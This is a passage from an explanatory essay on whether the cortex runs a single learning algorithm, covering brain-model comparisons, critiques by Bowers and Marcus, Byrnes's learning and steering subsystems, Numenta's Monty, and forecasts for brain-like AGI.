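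Early layers best matched early brain responses and areas near the primary visual cortex. Later layers tended to match later responses and areas further forward, some of them in the prefrontal cortex. The networks also came to match visual areas early in training and prefrontal areas much later. The areas matched last are those that expand most between infancy and adulthood. This parallel with child development is intriguing, but all the scans were of adults.

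To test the effect of experience, the team trained three copies of one network, each on 10 million images of a single kind: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the copy trained on everyday photographs became the most brain-like, even when compared with the primary visual cortex. That fits the idea that visual areas learn from what people see.

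The match is weaker evidence that the rest of the cortex runs the same algorithm. Seven other vision models, including convolutional networks, gave similar results, so the match isn't specific to the transformer. The prefrontal cortex was also responding to pictures, so a network could predict part of that response without planning or making decisions as the prefrontal cortex does.

### Does predicting the brain mean working like it?

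In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that good predictions of brain activity reveal little about mechanism. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs, so a model can predict brain activity using a different feature from the one the brain uses.

Suppose a brain area responds to round shapes and a model unit responds to smooth textures. In a collection of pictures where half the objects are round, half are smooth, and 90% are either both or neither, the two responses have a correlation of 0.8. In new pictures where half of the round objects and half of the others are smooth, the correlation drops to zero. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and argue that networks often fail such tests.

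In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained to recognize objects showed some well-known features of human vision, such as confusing an object with its mirror image. They also showed the "Thatcher effect", in which people barely notice when the eyes and mouth of an upside-down face have been flipped relative to the rest of it. But the networks lacked other features, including the way people process three-dimensional shapes and partly hidden objects.

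In a reply published alongside Bowers's article, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses about vision, rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one. In another reply, James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that a theory of vision has to make predictions for any image, which few traditional psychological theories can do, and that scientists should compare all models on a common set of tests.

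These are good reasons to keep using networks in vision research, but they don't support the inference that the cortex runs one algorithm. If deep networks can express many hypotheses, their general success doesn't favour the hypothesis that all cortical areas learn by one rule. The rearing experiments come closer to what Bowers and colleagues ask for, because the experimenters changed one aspect of the input and the models had to reproduce the effect of that change.

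### From transformer operations to cortical layers

Some researchers look for the transformer's operations in the circuits of the cortex. König and Negrello (2026) propose a detailed correspondence between the two in *The neuroscience of transformers*.

| Part of a transformer | Proposed counterpart in the cortex |
|---|---|
| Token | A cortical column |
| Value | Signals from layer 4, which receives input from the thalamus, to layers 2 and 3 |
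| Key | Sideways connections between columns, mainly in layers 2 and 3 |
| Query | Feedback from other areas, which arrives in layer 1 |
| Attention weight | The multiplying effect when these signals meet in a neuron's branches |
| Feed-forward step | Further processing within the column |

If the visual cortex worked like this, the column for one piece of a contour could draw on the columns for other pieces, much as "barked" drew on "dog" in the first section's example of attention. König and Negrello call the mapping speculative and say that the cortex would not follow the transformer's equations literally. One of their testable predictions is that neighbouring cells that respond alike to simple stimuli should respond differently during complex tasks.

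Their proposal is less uniform than it looks in the table. They think that only higher areas match queries and keys flexibly, and that early sensory areas use fixed connections and synchronised rhythms instead. It is debatable whether this counts as one algorithm with different settings, because fixed connections can't change what a column attends to from one moment to the next.

Shah (2026) makes a bolder claim in a talk summary, *The transformer may be the universal cortical microcircuit*. Brains must keep their wiring short, and earlier work found that convolutional networks lose some accuracy when engineers arrange their units to save wiring. Shah reports that vision transformers keep their accuracy under this constraint and also reproduce the layout of early and late visual areas. He attributes the match to the multiplications within attention, not to its ability to connect distant points.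 This goes further than an analogy because it compares simulations with brain data. But the summary gives no figures and covers only the visual areas that recognize objects, so "universal" is a conjecture.

A model from Oxford starts from the cortex's own wiring. Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity*, propose that layers 2 and 3 predict the next sensory input, while layer 5 receives the actual input and provides the correction. Signals from the thalamus reach layer 5 directly but reach layers 2 and 3 only after a detour through layer 4. This delay means that the predicting layers have slightly old information when the new input arrives. Learning reduces

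$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{prediction} - \text{activity in layer 5})^2$$

If trained on this loss alone, the circuit could minimize it by producing the same constant activity everywhere. The team therefore also trained layer 5 to reconstruct its own input.

In one simulation, the circuit learned to predict how fast a scene should move past a running mouse. If it predicts a speed of 3 and the scene suddenly stops, the activity in layer 5 is 0 and the loss, half the squared difference, is 4.5. The slope of the loss is +3 with respect to the prediction and −3 with respect to layer 5, so the error has opposite signs in the two places. Similarly, when experimenters stopped the scene for real mice, the voltage rose in most neurons in layers 2 and 3 and fell in almost all the excitatory neurons in layer 5.

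The model also reproduces the sparser activity of layers 2 and 3 and a pattern in how synapses between the layers strengthen or weaken. It matches the size of some responses less accurately. Mice that had learned to connect running with movement of the scene reacted two to three times as strongly to a mismatch as mice that had not, but the two versions of the model reacted about equally.

Nejad and colleagues compared their simulations with existing recordings from other laboratories and propose new experiments to test the model. The University of Oxford made a stronger claim in its announcement, saying that the work demonstrates "for the first time" that cortical circuitry can explain many kinds of learning. The simulated circuit learns by gradient descent, although it still learned when the team replaced the precise feedback connections with random ones, which would be easier for a brain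 to grow. Since most of the neocortex has layers 2 to 5, the same circuit could in principle learn from sound or touch. So far, the simulations have used striped patches, handwritten digits and the running mouse.

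## Could a cortex of specialised parts fit the same evidence?

The results of Saxe and colleagues on sight, hearing and touch would also fit a cortex with a different algorithm for each sense. In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, with Adam Marblestone and Tom Dean, suggested that the cortex combines many elementary computations, much as a processor has separate instructions for adding, comparing and moving numbers. They argued that after nearly forty years researchers still did not agree on what the single cortical computation would be, and that there was little evidence that any uniform system could handle language or abstract thought.

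### A catalogue of cortical computations

A companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), lists ten computations, with possible mechanisms and locations for each. Marcus and colleagues call the list preliminary and defend the general approach rather than the individual entries.

One entry is gain control, which keeps neurons sensitive in both dim and bright light. A neuron can do this by dividing its input by the total input to its neighbourhood plus a constant. If the neuron receives 20, the neighbourhood receives 80 and the constant is 10, the output is 20/90, or 0.22. If the light becomes twice as bright, both inputs double and the output is 40/170, or 0.24. The output therefore depends mostly on the pattern of light rather than its brightness.

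Another entry is working memory, which we use to hold a phone number in mind. Marcus and colleagues place it in the prefrontal cortex, where neurons connected in loops may keep each other active after the input ends.

They support their view with physical differences between areas. Spines are the tiny bumps on neurons that receive most excitatory synapses, and the main excitatory neurons of the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many of them as their counterparts in the primary visual areas. Neurons in the frontal cortex are also more likely to connect back to each other. In the motor cortex, the dominant local connections run down from layer 2 to layer 5, while primary sensory areas have prominent upward connections.

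Some of these differences could be hyperparameters. Suppose a group of neurons excites itself, so that its activity at each step is *w* times its activity at the previous step. With *w* = 0.5, only 3% of the activity remains after five steps, which suits an area that has to follow a changing scene. With *w* = 0.98, 90% remains, which suits an area that has to remember. A scientist who understood the first circuit would be well on the way to understanding the second, so they would pass Byrnes's test for uniformity. It is harder to explain with a hyperparameter why the main connections in the motor cortex run in a different direction.

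Marcus and colleagues also suggest how areas of the cortex could look so similar under the microscope yet compute different things. Two neurons of the same shape in the same layer could carry different molecular tags. One might form synapses only with cells that carry a matching tag, while the other might adjust its synapses according to activity. Gene activity does vary across the cortex, but Marcus and colleagues say nobody knows whether such tags control local wiring.

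In 2014 they could write that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and language. That argument about what uniform systems can do is now out of date, though the anatomical evidence is unaffected. Anyone who doubted uniformity mainly because of that lack of progress belongs in the top row of the earlier Bayesian table.

### Byrnes's entry-by-entry reply

*Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (Byrnes, 2020) tries to explain all ten entries with a single algorithm. In Byrnes's sketch, the cortex builds many small models, each predicting whether other models or incoming signals will be on or off. Compatible models can combine, so "purple" and "jar" make "purple jar", while contradictory models compete.

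| Computation | Mechanism and location in the 2014 list | Byrnes's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid perceptual classification | Detectors whose responses later cells pool; visual system | Every area classifies its input |
| Working memory | Self-sustaining activity; prefrontal cortex | Models fade gradually when no longer in use |
| Decision making | Learning from reward, or competition between groups of neurons; prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | The basal ganglia, deep in the brain, boost the pattern that promises most reward |
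| Routing of information | Several mechanisms; many areas | Each model sends its predictions where they apply |
| Sequencing of events | Chains of activity in language and motor areas; serial memory in the prefrontal cortex | Every area can learn sequences |

Byrnes is most persuasive about sequences. People learn what a splash looks like as easily as what a still object looks like, so visual areas probably deal with time too. His account of working memory is the least persuasive, because gradual fading doesn't explain how someone can keep a phone number in mind while a friend is talking. He says he hasn't really looked into the matter.

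Two of the ten entries, routing and gain control, hardly count against uniformity, because Marcus and colleagues place them in many areas. One algorithm can contain several operations, as a transformer block does.

Byrnes later added a warning that he wrote the post early in his study of neuroscience and that it has "a number of mistakes and confusions". He keeps it online only for historical interest. He also hadn't programmed the algorithm, so the post can't show that it would work. But he is still right that ten different functions don't necessarily require ten different algorithms.

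### Two ways to remember who chased whom

Even a working program would not have settled the matter, because the brain may use a different algorithm to do the same job. One example is variable binding, also on the 2014 list, which means temporarily connecting a role, such as the subject of a sentence, with whatever fills it. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" must remember which animal is the subject and which is the object.

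One proposed mechanism represents roles and words as patterns of activity and multiplies them. A toy version uses four numbers for each:

| Item | Pattern |
|---|---|
| subject | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| object | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| dog | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| cat | (1, 1, −1, 1) |

Multiplying "subject" by "dog", entry by entry, gives (1, −1, 1, 1). Doing the same for "object" and "cat" gives (1, 1, 1, −1). The memory of the sentence is their sum, (2, 0, 2, 0). To find the subject, the circuit multiplies this memory by the "subject" pattern, which leaves it unchanged. It then scores each animal by multiplying the result by that animal's pattern, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The score is 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Using the "object" pattern instead gives 0 for "dog" and 4 for "cat".

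Another mechanism uses addresses. To represent "the dog chased the cat", one group of neurons in the prefrontal cortex stores "dog", a second stores "cat", and a third stores the location of the group that holds the subject. When the question is who did the chasing, the basal ganglia use this address to let signals out of the "dog" group. This mechanism produces the right answer without any multiplication.

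A listener could give the same correct answers with either mechanism. Researchers using brain scans have found separate places in the human brain that seem to represent the words filling different sentence roles. This finding fits separate stores, but Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) point out in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* that it also fits the multiplication of patterns. Disrupting one small group of neurons would be a better test. With separate stores, a person might forget the dog and remember the cat. If the two words are spread over the same neurons, memory for both should get worse.

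A language model can also use attention to keep track of who chased whom. This shows that a general learner can acquire the skill, but the cortex might still use addresses, multiplied patterns or something else. The same reasoning applies to Marcus and colleagues, because even if addresses seem the natural solution to an engineer, that alone is not evidence that the cortex has a special circuit for them.

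### Does evolution prefer one algorithm?

Parsimony favours one algorithm over ten only if evolution tends to produce simple designs. Marcus and colleagues point out that evolution often adds complexity by duplicating a part and then modifying the copy.

When a gene is copied, one copy can take on a new job while the other keeps doing the old one. Lysozyme, a protein found in tears, breaks down the walls of bacteria. Its gene was copied long ago, and one copy gradually came to make a protein that helps mammals produce milk sugar, while the other still made lysozyme. This weakens Byrnes's argument that evolution could not turn one cortical algorithm into an unrelated one by small useful steps. An old cortical area could have kept doing its work while a new area, built on the same plan, changed.

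There is also an evolutionary reason for areas to share an algorithm. Marblestone and colleagues note that if every area uses the same general learning method, a mutation that improves the method helps all of them. With ten separate methods, ten improvements would have to evolve. But a shared method makes it harder to keep a mutation that helps vision but harms planning, so sharing is most useful when the same changes help everywhere. The earlier comparisons of architectures suggest that this is roughly true of sight, sound and text, at least when data are plentiful, but they provide little evidence about planning.

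### One learning method, many objectives

Marblestone argued for specialised computations in 2014. Two years later, he and new co-authors described a brain whose parts could share a learning method and still be specialised. They proposed that the brain optimises objectives, that these differ between areas and change as a child develops, and that learning takes place within specialised structures such as the hippocampus and basal ganglia. They also considered that the six-layered cortex might be a common optimiser, with the rest of the brain supplying it with different objectives.

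A simple way to write this for area *a* at age *t* is

$$L_a(t) = \text{prediction error}_a + \lambda_a(t)\times\text{special error}_a$$

The first term is the same kind of error in every area, while the second depends on what the area needs to learn. λ sets the second term's weight at a given age. In the strictest version of cortical uniformity, λ would be zero everywhere and areas would differ only in their inputs and settings.

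Special objectives could make a child's learning more efficient. Suppose hands fill 2% of what a baby sees and a learner tries to predict the whole scene. If errors are equally large everywhere, hands account for only 2% of the total error. But hands show a baby what people do, so they deserve more attention. If a simple circuit marks likely hands and makes errors there count 20 times as much, their share rises to 40/138, or 29%.

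Such a circuit could find hands without containing a picture of one. Marblestone and colleagues describe a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues that starts with a rule for detecting things that move other objects. This crude detector picks out likely hands, and a second system uses them to learn what hands look like. A third cue is the hand's position relative to the body. Each cue can correct mistakes made with the others, so the final detector is better than the first. The model then learns to judge where people are looking, because faces often turn towards hands.

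Marblestone and colleagues suggest something similar for faces. A newborn could begin with a simple rule for finding faces, such as looking for two dark dots above a line. Once the infant can find faces, signals from brain areas that respond to social rewards could train the same part of the cortex to tell expressions apart.

This view explains why general architectures work well and why the brain still has specialised regions. A shared optimiser can learn from many kinds of signal, just as gradient descent can. A region for faces appears in much the same place in different people because innate wiring gives that place the same kinds of input and objective. The robot model π0.7 similarly combines two transformers with different objectives.

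Byrnes's version of uniformity allows this arrangement. Marblestone and colleagues don't commit to it, and also consider that local circuits may differ enough for sensory and prefrontal areas to learn in qualitatively different ways. Their view requires the brain to have an efficient substitute for backpropagation, and nobody has established that it does. It is also testable only if researchers measure the objectives or specify them in advance, because someone who can choose a new objective for every area and age can explain almost any pattern of specialisation after the fact.

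### What philosophers make of deep learning

Philosophers have a related dispute about how much of the mind is innate. In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, Robert Long (2024) calls a system nativist if it starts with some features specific to a domain, such as language or faces, and empiricist if it starts only with general ones. On this definition, a brain with Ullman's hand detector is nativist even if its whole cortex uses one learning rule, so evidence for innate structure is not necessarily evidence for several cortical algorithms.

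Nativists and empiricists both accept that learning requires something innate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that no nativist doubts this, and that nativists often mean innate learning mechanisms rather than innate knowledge. Cameron Buckner, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that deep learning vindicates a moderate empiricism, and complains that people who assess deep learning usually have a cruder kind in mind. A moderate empiricist can accept a built-in attention mechanism, for example, as long as it works for any subject.

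*In Defense of Nativism*, by Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, argues that neither nativism nor empiricism deserves to be the default view and that the existing evidence favours nativism. Their 2024 book, *The Building Blocks of Thought*, makes the case at length and rejects the claim that deep learning has shifted the evidence towards empiricism.

Studies of blind people provide some of the strongest evidence for innate organisation. In 2009 Bradford Mahon and colleagues scanned people as they heard the names of animals and of objects such as tools. Parts of the visual cortex responded more to one category than the other, and the layout was similar in sighted people and in people blind from birth. The division therefore can't come from visual experience. But it could come from innate differences in how these parts connect to the rest of the brain, for example to areas that control the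 use of tools, and a uniform cortex could have such differences.

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, takes a position between Buckner and the nativists. He argues that deep learning supports the old idea that a single, gradual, error-correcting way of learning works in many domains. In his view, it also defeats the argument that the mind *must* contain a great deal of innate knowledge because no learning process could be powerful enough. But he thinks it does not weaken the evidence from child psychology for innate biases about number, space and other people's actions. He mentions a proposal by Celia Heyes and colleagues that evolution has specialised mainly perception, attention, motivation and motor control, while the central learning process has remained general. This proposal is close to the idea of a shared optimiser with special objectives.

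One traditional argument for nativism is that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate help. Long points out that this doesn't show that AI needs such help, because AI systems often have far more data. For the same reason, a model trained on trillions of words can't refute the argument about children. The BabyLM experiments are more relevant because they limit the data. A machine that learned grammar from a child's experience without specific innate help would show that the help is unnecessary, though not that children do without it. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) is therefore too strict when it argues that AI bears on the human question only if it learns the way people do.

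### Where the views predict different things

Much of the existing evidence is consistent with strict uniformity, with a shared learning method applied to different objectives, and with a set of distinct algorithms. The three predict different results in experiments that nobody has yet carried out in full.

| Experiment | One algorithm and one objective | One learning rule, different objectives | Different algorithms |
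|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how synapses change in several areas and fit a learning rule | One rule fits, with local settings | One rule fits once each area's objective is included | Different areas need different rules |
| Send visual signals to the prefrontal cortex from early life | It develops visual responses, within the limits of its wiring | It develops responses to whatever visual features serve its own objective | It develops poor visual responses or none |
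| Disturb learned connections and watch the recovery | Every area returns to good prediction of its input | Areas recover different kinds of performance | Areas recover by different processes |

In 2014 Marcus and colleagues found no published report of anyone successfully rerouting vision to the prefrontal cortex. They took this as indirect evidence against uniformity, but it is weak, because few laboratories may have tried. In the ferret experiments, the developing nerve fibres followed molecular signals that the visual and auditory areas share. The prefrontal cortex may lack those signals, so an attempt might fail more because of how nerve fibres grow than because of how the cortex learns.

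For the recovery experiment, Marblestone and colleagues suggest a brain-machine interface, which lets an animal control something such as a cursor with its neural activity. If the experimenters changed which neurons moved the cursor, a correct theory of the area's objective should predict how the neurons reorganise. Measuring the learning rule directly is harder because it requires tracking many synapses at once while an animal learns.

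Computer experiments could also compare the views. Researchers could train a system that uses one learning rule on about as much sight, sound and movement as a child experiences. They would let only a few settings differ between areas, such as the learning rate and how long activity lasts, because with hundreds of adjustable settings one rule could imitate many others and the test would prove little. As Singer and colleagues did, the team would choose the settings without looking at the brain data, then compare the system's activity with recordings from several cortical areas. Rival systems would train on the same data but have a separate objective or learning rule for each area.

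*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends training models on natural data to answer this kind of question, because researchers can then find out which features of a model or its data are necessary. It describes networks that learned to work out the camera's position from several views of a scene and then matched people at judging three-dimensional shape. That success hints that some skills need their own training objective, unless a general prediction objective can do as well on the same data.

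The case for distinct algorithms would be much weaker if a single rule with local settings matched its rivals in every area. A rule that matched them in sight, hearing and touch but fell behind in planning would fit the view of Marcus and colleagues. They accept that the primary sensory areas may share a way of recognizing patterns, but think the frontal areas may have diverged far from it.

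## What follows for the design of brain-like AGI?

If the cortex is uniform, building brain-like AGI requires finding one learning algorithm, a wiring plan and a set of training signals. The wiring plan may be complicated, since a 2016 study by Matthew Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. But Byrnes points out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that engineers could copy much of the plan from published neuroscience. They may not need all of it, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

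If the cortex is a set of specialised parts, the builder may have to discover each part separately and also work out how they exchange information. The 2016 proposal of one learning method with different objectives falls between this view and the single-algorithm view. If it is right, the hard part is working out the training signals.

### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. One, the learning subsystem, consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum (which lies beneath the cortex and helps select actions) and the cerebellum (which is at the back of the brain and helps coordinate movement). He thinks all three learn from scratch. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10%.

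The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, temperature and other basic needs. The subsystem produces reflexes and sends the learning subsystem signals to learn from, such as pain, or pleasure at eating when hungry. It is largely innate, and experience changes it only in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores a number but doesn't learn to recognize anything.

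The steering subsystem needs its own senses to send the right signal at the right time. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. These detectors are crude, but they can help train the much more capable cortex, as the hand detector did in Ullman's model.

Marblestone builds on this division in an essay for Asterisk magazine. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals, where neuroscience can still surprise them. Evolution could not just reward survival or having offspring, because an animal would get that signal far too late to learn from it. Instead, it made many intermediate things rewarding, such as warmth, play and exploration. These rewards differ between species, which could explain why squirrels learn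 to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, although their cortices have much the same structure.

Part of his evidence is a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution stored most of its detailed instructions there, but these regions also control breathing and hormones, which may require many cell types that do nothing to train the cortex.

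Songbirds provide better evidence. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to whether a note was closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these corrections. So a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned, and can change what it rewards depending on the situation.

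### How an instinct could find a learned concept

Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire may feel ashamed. The steering subsystem presumably helps produce this feeling, but it has no circuit for "scientist", and the genome can't specify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent that concept.

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, such as flinch or laugh. The simplest rule that would work is

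$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(s-p)\,x_i, \qquad p=\sum_j w_j x_j$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of input neuron *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of its connection, *p* is the prediction and *s* is what the steering subsystem actually does.

Suppose one neuron is active whenever a child sees the neighbour's dog and another whenever the child is in the street. The dog always barks, and loud barking triggers an innate flinch (*s* = 1). Both connections start at zero and the learning rate η is 0.5.

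| Walk | Prediction | Actual flinch | "Dog" connection afterwards | "Street" connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street with dog | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Street without dog | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Street with dog | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Street without dog | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With more walks, the "dog" connection approaches 1 and the "street" connection approaches 0, even though neither neuron was labeled. The circuit can now predict a flinch when the child sees the dog, before it barks. This learning needs only one layer of adjustable connections, so it avoids the problem of how neurons could carry out backpropagation.

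Byrnes predicts hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, mainly in the striatum. Marblestone thinks the details of the theory are far from validated, and that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects.

### Competing views of the learning algorithm

Even people who accept this division disagree about what algorithm the learning subsystem runs. Some think transformers are already general enough. Nicolò Fusi, a Microsoft researcher, says in the company's podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* that recurrent networks and related designs could also learn from language, images or sound. He thinks transformers succeeded because they run efficiently on computers and place few restrictions on how information flows through the model. That fits the earlier comparisons, in which several architectures did about equally well.

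In the comments on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a reader who has modelled the basal ganglia suggests that the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer, in that both build a large model that predicts the world. On this view, language models lack an equivalent of the brain regions below the cortex. If so, a builder could keep the transformer and add a steering system, whether or not the cortex is uniform.

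Byrnes believes that the cortex is uniform but runs an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. He expects it to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns a model of what its actions lead to and uses it to compare plans, favouring those with higher predicted reward. It would also learn continually, unlike a language model whose weights stay fixed after training. The podcast illustrates this with an example from Hawkins's *On Intelligence*. Someone who corrects the height of an uneven basement step stumbles the next time they go down, but after three or four trips the new step feels normal, and they haven't forgotten anything else.

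Hawkins also thinks the cortex is uniform but proposes a different algorithm. In his Thousand Brains Theory, each cortical column learns complete models of objects, recording what it senses at each location in a coordinate system attached to the object. Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, the company where Hawkins developed the theory, says in the podcast that the cortex has about 100,000 such columns, which work in parallel and reach agreement by something like voting.

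The last view is that each modality needs its own built-in structure. If Marcus and colleagues are right about the frontal areas, for instance, a good algorithm for recognising objects would not be a good one for planning. The difficulties with robot movements and raw speech give this view some support. But engineers overcame the difficulties with robot movements by changing the input format, so a builder may need specialised sense organs more than specialised cortical algorithms.

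### The Thousand Brains Project tries its theory

Hawkins's team has started to turn the theory into software. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a system of repeated learning modules, each based on a cortical column, that should be able to model objects in any modality and at any level of abstraction. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested the first version, Monty, on simulated household objects.

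Monty sees only a small patch of an object at a time. A sensor module converts the patch into a message that gives its location, the orientation of the surface and details such as colour. During training, a learning module stores these messages as points in a three-dimensional model of the object. To recognize an object later, the module considers many hypotheses at once, each consisting of an object, its rotation and a location on it. When the sensor moves, every hypothesis updates its location:

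$$x_t = x_{t-1} + R^{-1}v_t$$

where *v<sub>t</sub>* is the movement and *R* is the hypothesised rotation of the object. If the sensor then finds what the stored model predicts at the new location, the hypothesis gains evidence. If the surface points the wrong way, it loses evidence.

A curved surface could belong to a mug or a soup can, for example. Monty can compare its two best hypotheses, find the point where the stored shapes differ most and move its sensor there. Finding a handle rules out the can. Several modules can also share evidence, after adjusting for the distance between their sensors, so they need fewer movements.

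Monty learned 77 objects from 14 rotations each and was then tested under increasingly difficult conditions.

| Test | Objects recognized |
|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% |
| Familiar rotations with sensor noise | 95.1% |
| New rotations | 93.0% |
| New rotations with noise, all objects turned blue | 73.1% |

These results are good for so little training, and a strong bias towards three-dimensional shape explains much of them. Monty counts mismatched surfaces, but not mismatched colours, as evidence against a hypothesis. This bias suits mugs and cans, but the results don't show that it would help with a sentence or a melody. Hawkins theorises that the cortex represents abstract concepts in coordinate systems too, which is a much bolder claim than anything the experiment tested.

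Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with Vision Transformers and report that it compares favourably in learning quickly, learning continually and using little computation. They gave the systems the same views of each object, and most of the transformers had already learned from 14 million pictures. But they did not train the transformers on cropped or otherwise altered pictures, the standard remedy when data are scarce. At test time, a transformer received one picture of the whole object, whereas Monty could explore the visible surface step by step.

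The Monty experiment provides little evidence about uniformity because it never tested the same learning module on different senses. Monty's "finger" followed surfaces closely but used a camera that measures colour and depth. Leadholm and colleagues leave voting between senses for future work. Each sense would need its own sensor module, so even a design based on Mountcastle's theory requires separate input processing. Monty was also given the name and rotation of every object during training, and all the objects were simulated and shown one at a time.

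### Could language models get there first?

Byrnes does not think language models will ever become AGI, no matter what training or software their developers add. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he writes that current models fall far short of this and that people impressed by their exam results overlook the gap.

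Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, so they have trouble going far beyond what people already know. Humans can go further, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. Byrnes says a language model trained on no grammatical text would not do the same. A 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, which a reader cites as an objection, hardly counts against his claim about imitation. Its artificial agents did develop signals with interpretable meanings, but they learned by pursuing goals together in a shared environment.

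A stronger objection is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. They also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test set from the research group Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had written 722 manuscripts, many of them with proofs in a computer-checkable form. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If most of the work is correct, existing human knowledge is not a firm limit on what models can do, at least where a computer can check the answer.

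Models can also work for longer without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% chance of completing a task of about 3.5 minutes. By May, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the longest it can reliably measure with its current tasks.

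Suppose that building a large company takes one person five years, or 10,000 working hours. That is 625 times as long as 16 hours, or a little over nine doublings. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, so the trend would reach 10,000 hours in about three years. This extrapolation is very rough, because running a company involves rivals, employees and changing goals, and success half the time on separate tasks doesn't guarantee success on a long chain of them. But we can still use it to test Byrnes's prediction. If he is right, progress on long, open-ended projects should stall well before then.

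Some evidence supports his view. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show a lasting limit, and later agents may do better.

Byrnes is one of several prominent sceptics. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the field has returned to an "age of research". Neither statement implies that the missing piece is in the cortex. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree and argues that AGI will very likely still use neural networks,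 because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. A system that combined a transformer with continual learning and a better reward system would support parts of both positions.

### How suddenly could brain-like AGI arrive?

Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI, which would work out almost everything much better and faster than people do, in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could take more or less time. He is more definite about the time from when the new approach starts to look promising to when it reaches superintelligence. He expects this to take at most about 30 person-years of research, and between zero and two calendar years.

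His reason is that intelligence has a fairly simple core. He considers the cortex an existence proof because it repeats a similar unit about 100 million times, yet humans used it to invent science and rockets. He compares the missing algorithm to an elegant mathematical proof, which may be short but take decades to find.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run and train a human-level AI at human speed. If he is right, computing power would not slow development much. About 520 cards could fit a twenty-year human upbringing into two weeks if the work divided perfectly. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to build such a system, and governments that monitor only giant data centres would miss most of these groups.

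One reader doubts the figure because the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. At one byte per synapse, that is 100,000 gigabytes, and a card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about 1/3,000 of that. The comparison is crude, since a synapse may not need a whole byte and a machine may not need to store every synapse. But Byrnes's estimate rests on his opinions about how the brain computes, and nobody has built a system that could confirm it.

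Uniformity matters a good deal for how suddenly all this could happen. Suppose that each missing algorithm takes ten years to find on average, with the same chance of success every year. A uniform cortex requires one discovery. With ten specialised algorithms, and ten teams searching at the same time, the average wait for the last one is

$$10\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{10}\right)\approx 29\ \text{years}$$

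On average, the last ten of those years are spent finding the tenth algorithm. Society would probably see powerful partial systems during that time and have a chance to prepare. The calculation assumes that the discoveries are independent, but one discovery might make the next easier, and AI itself might speed up the search.

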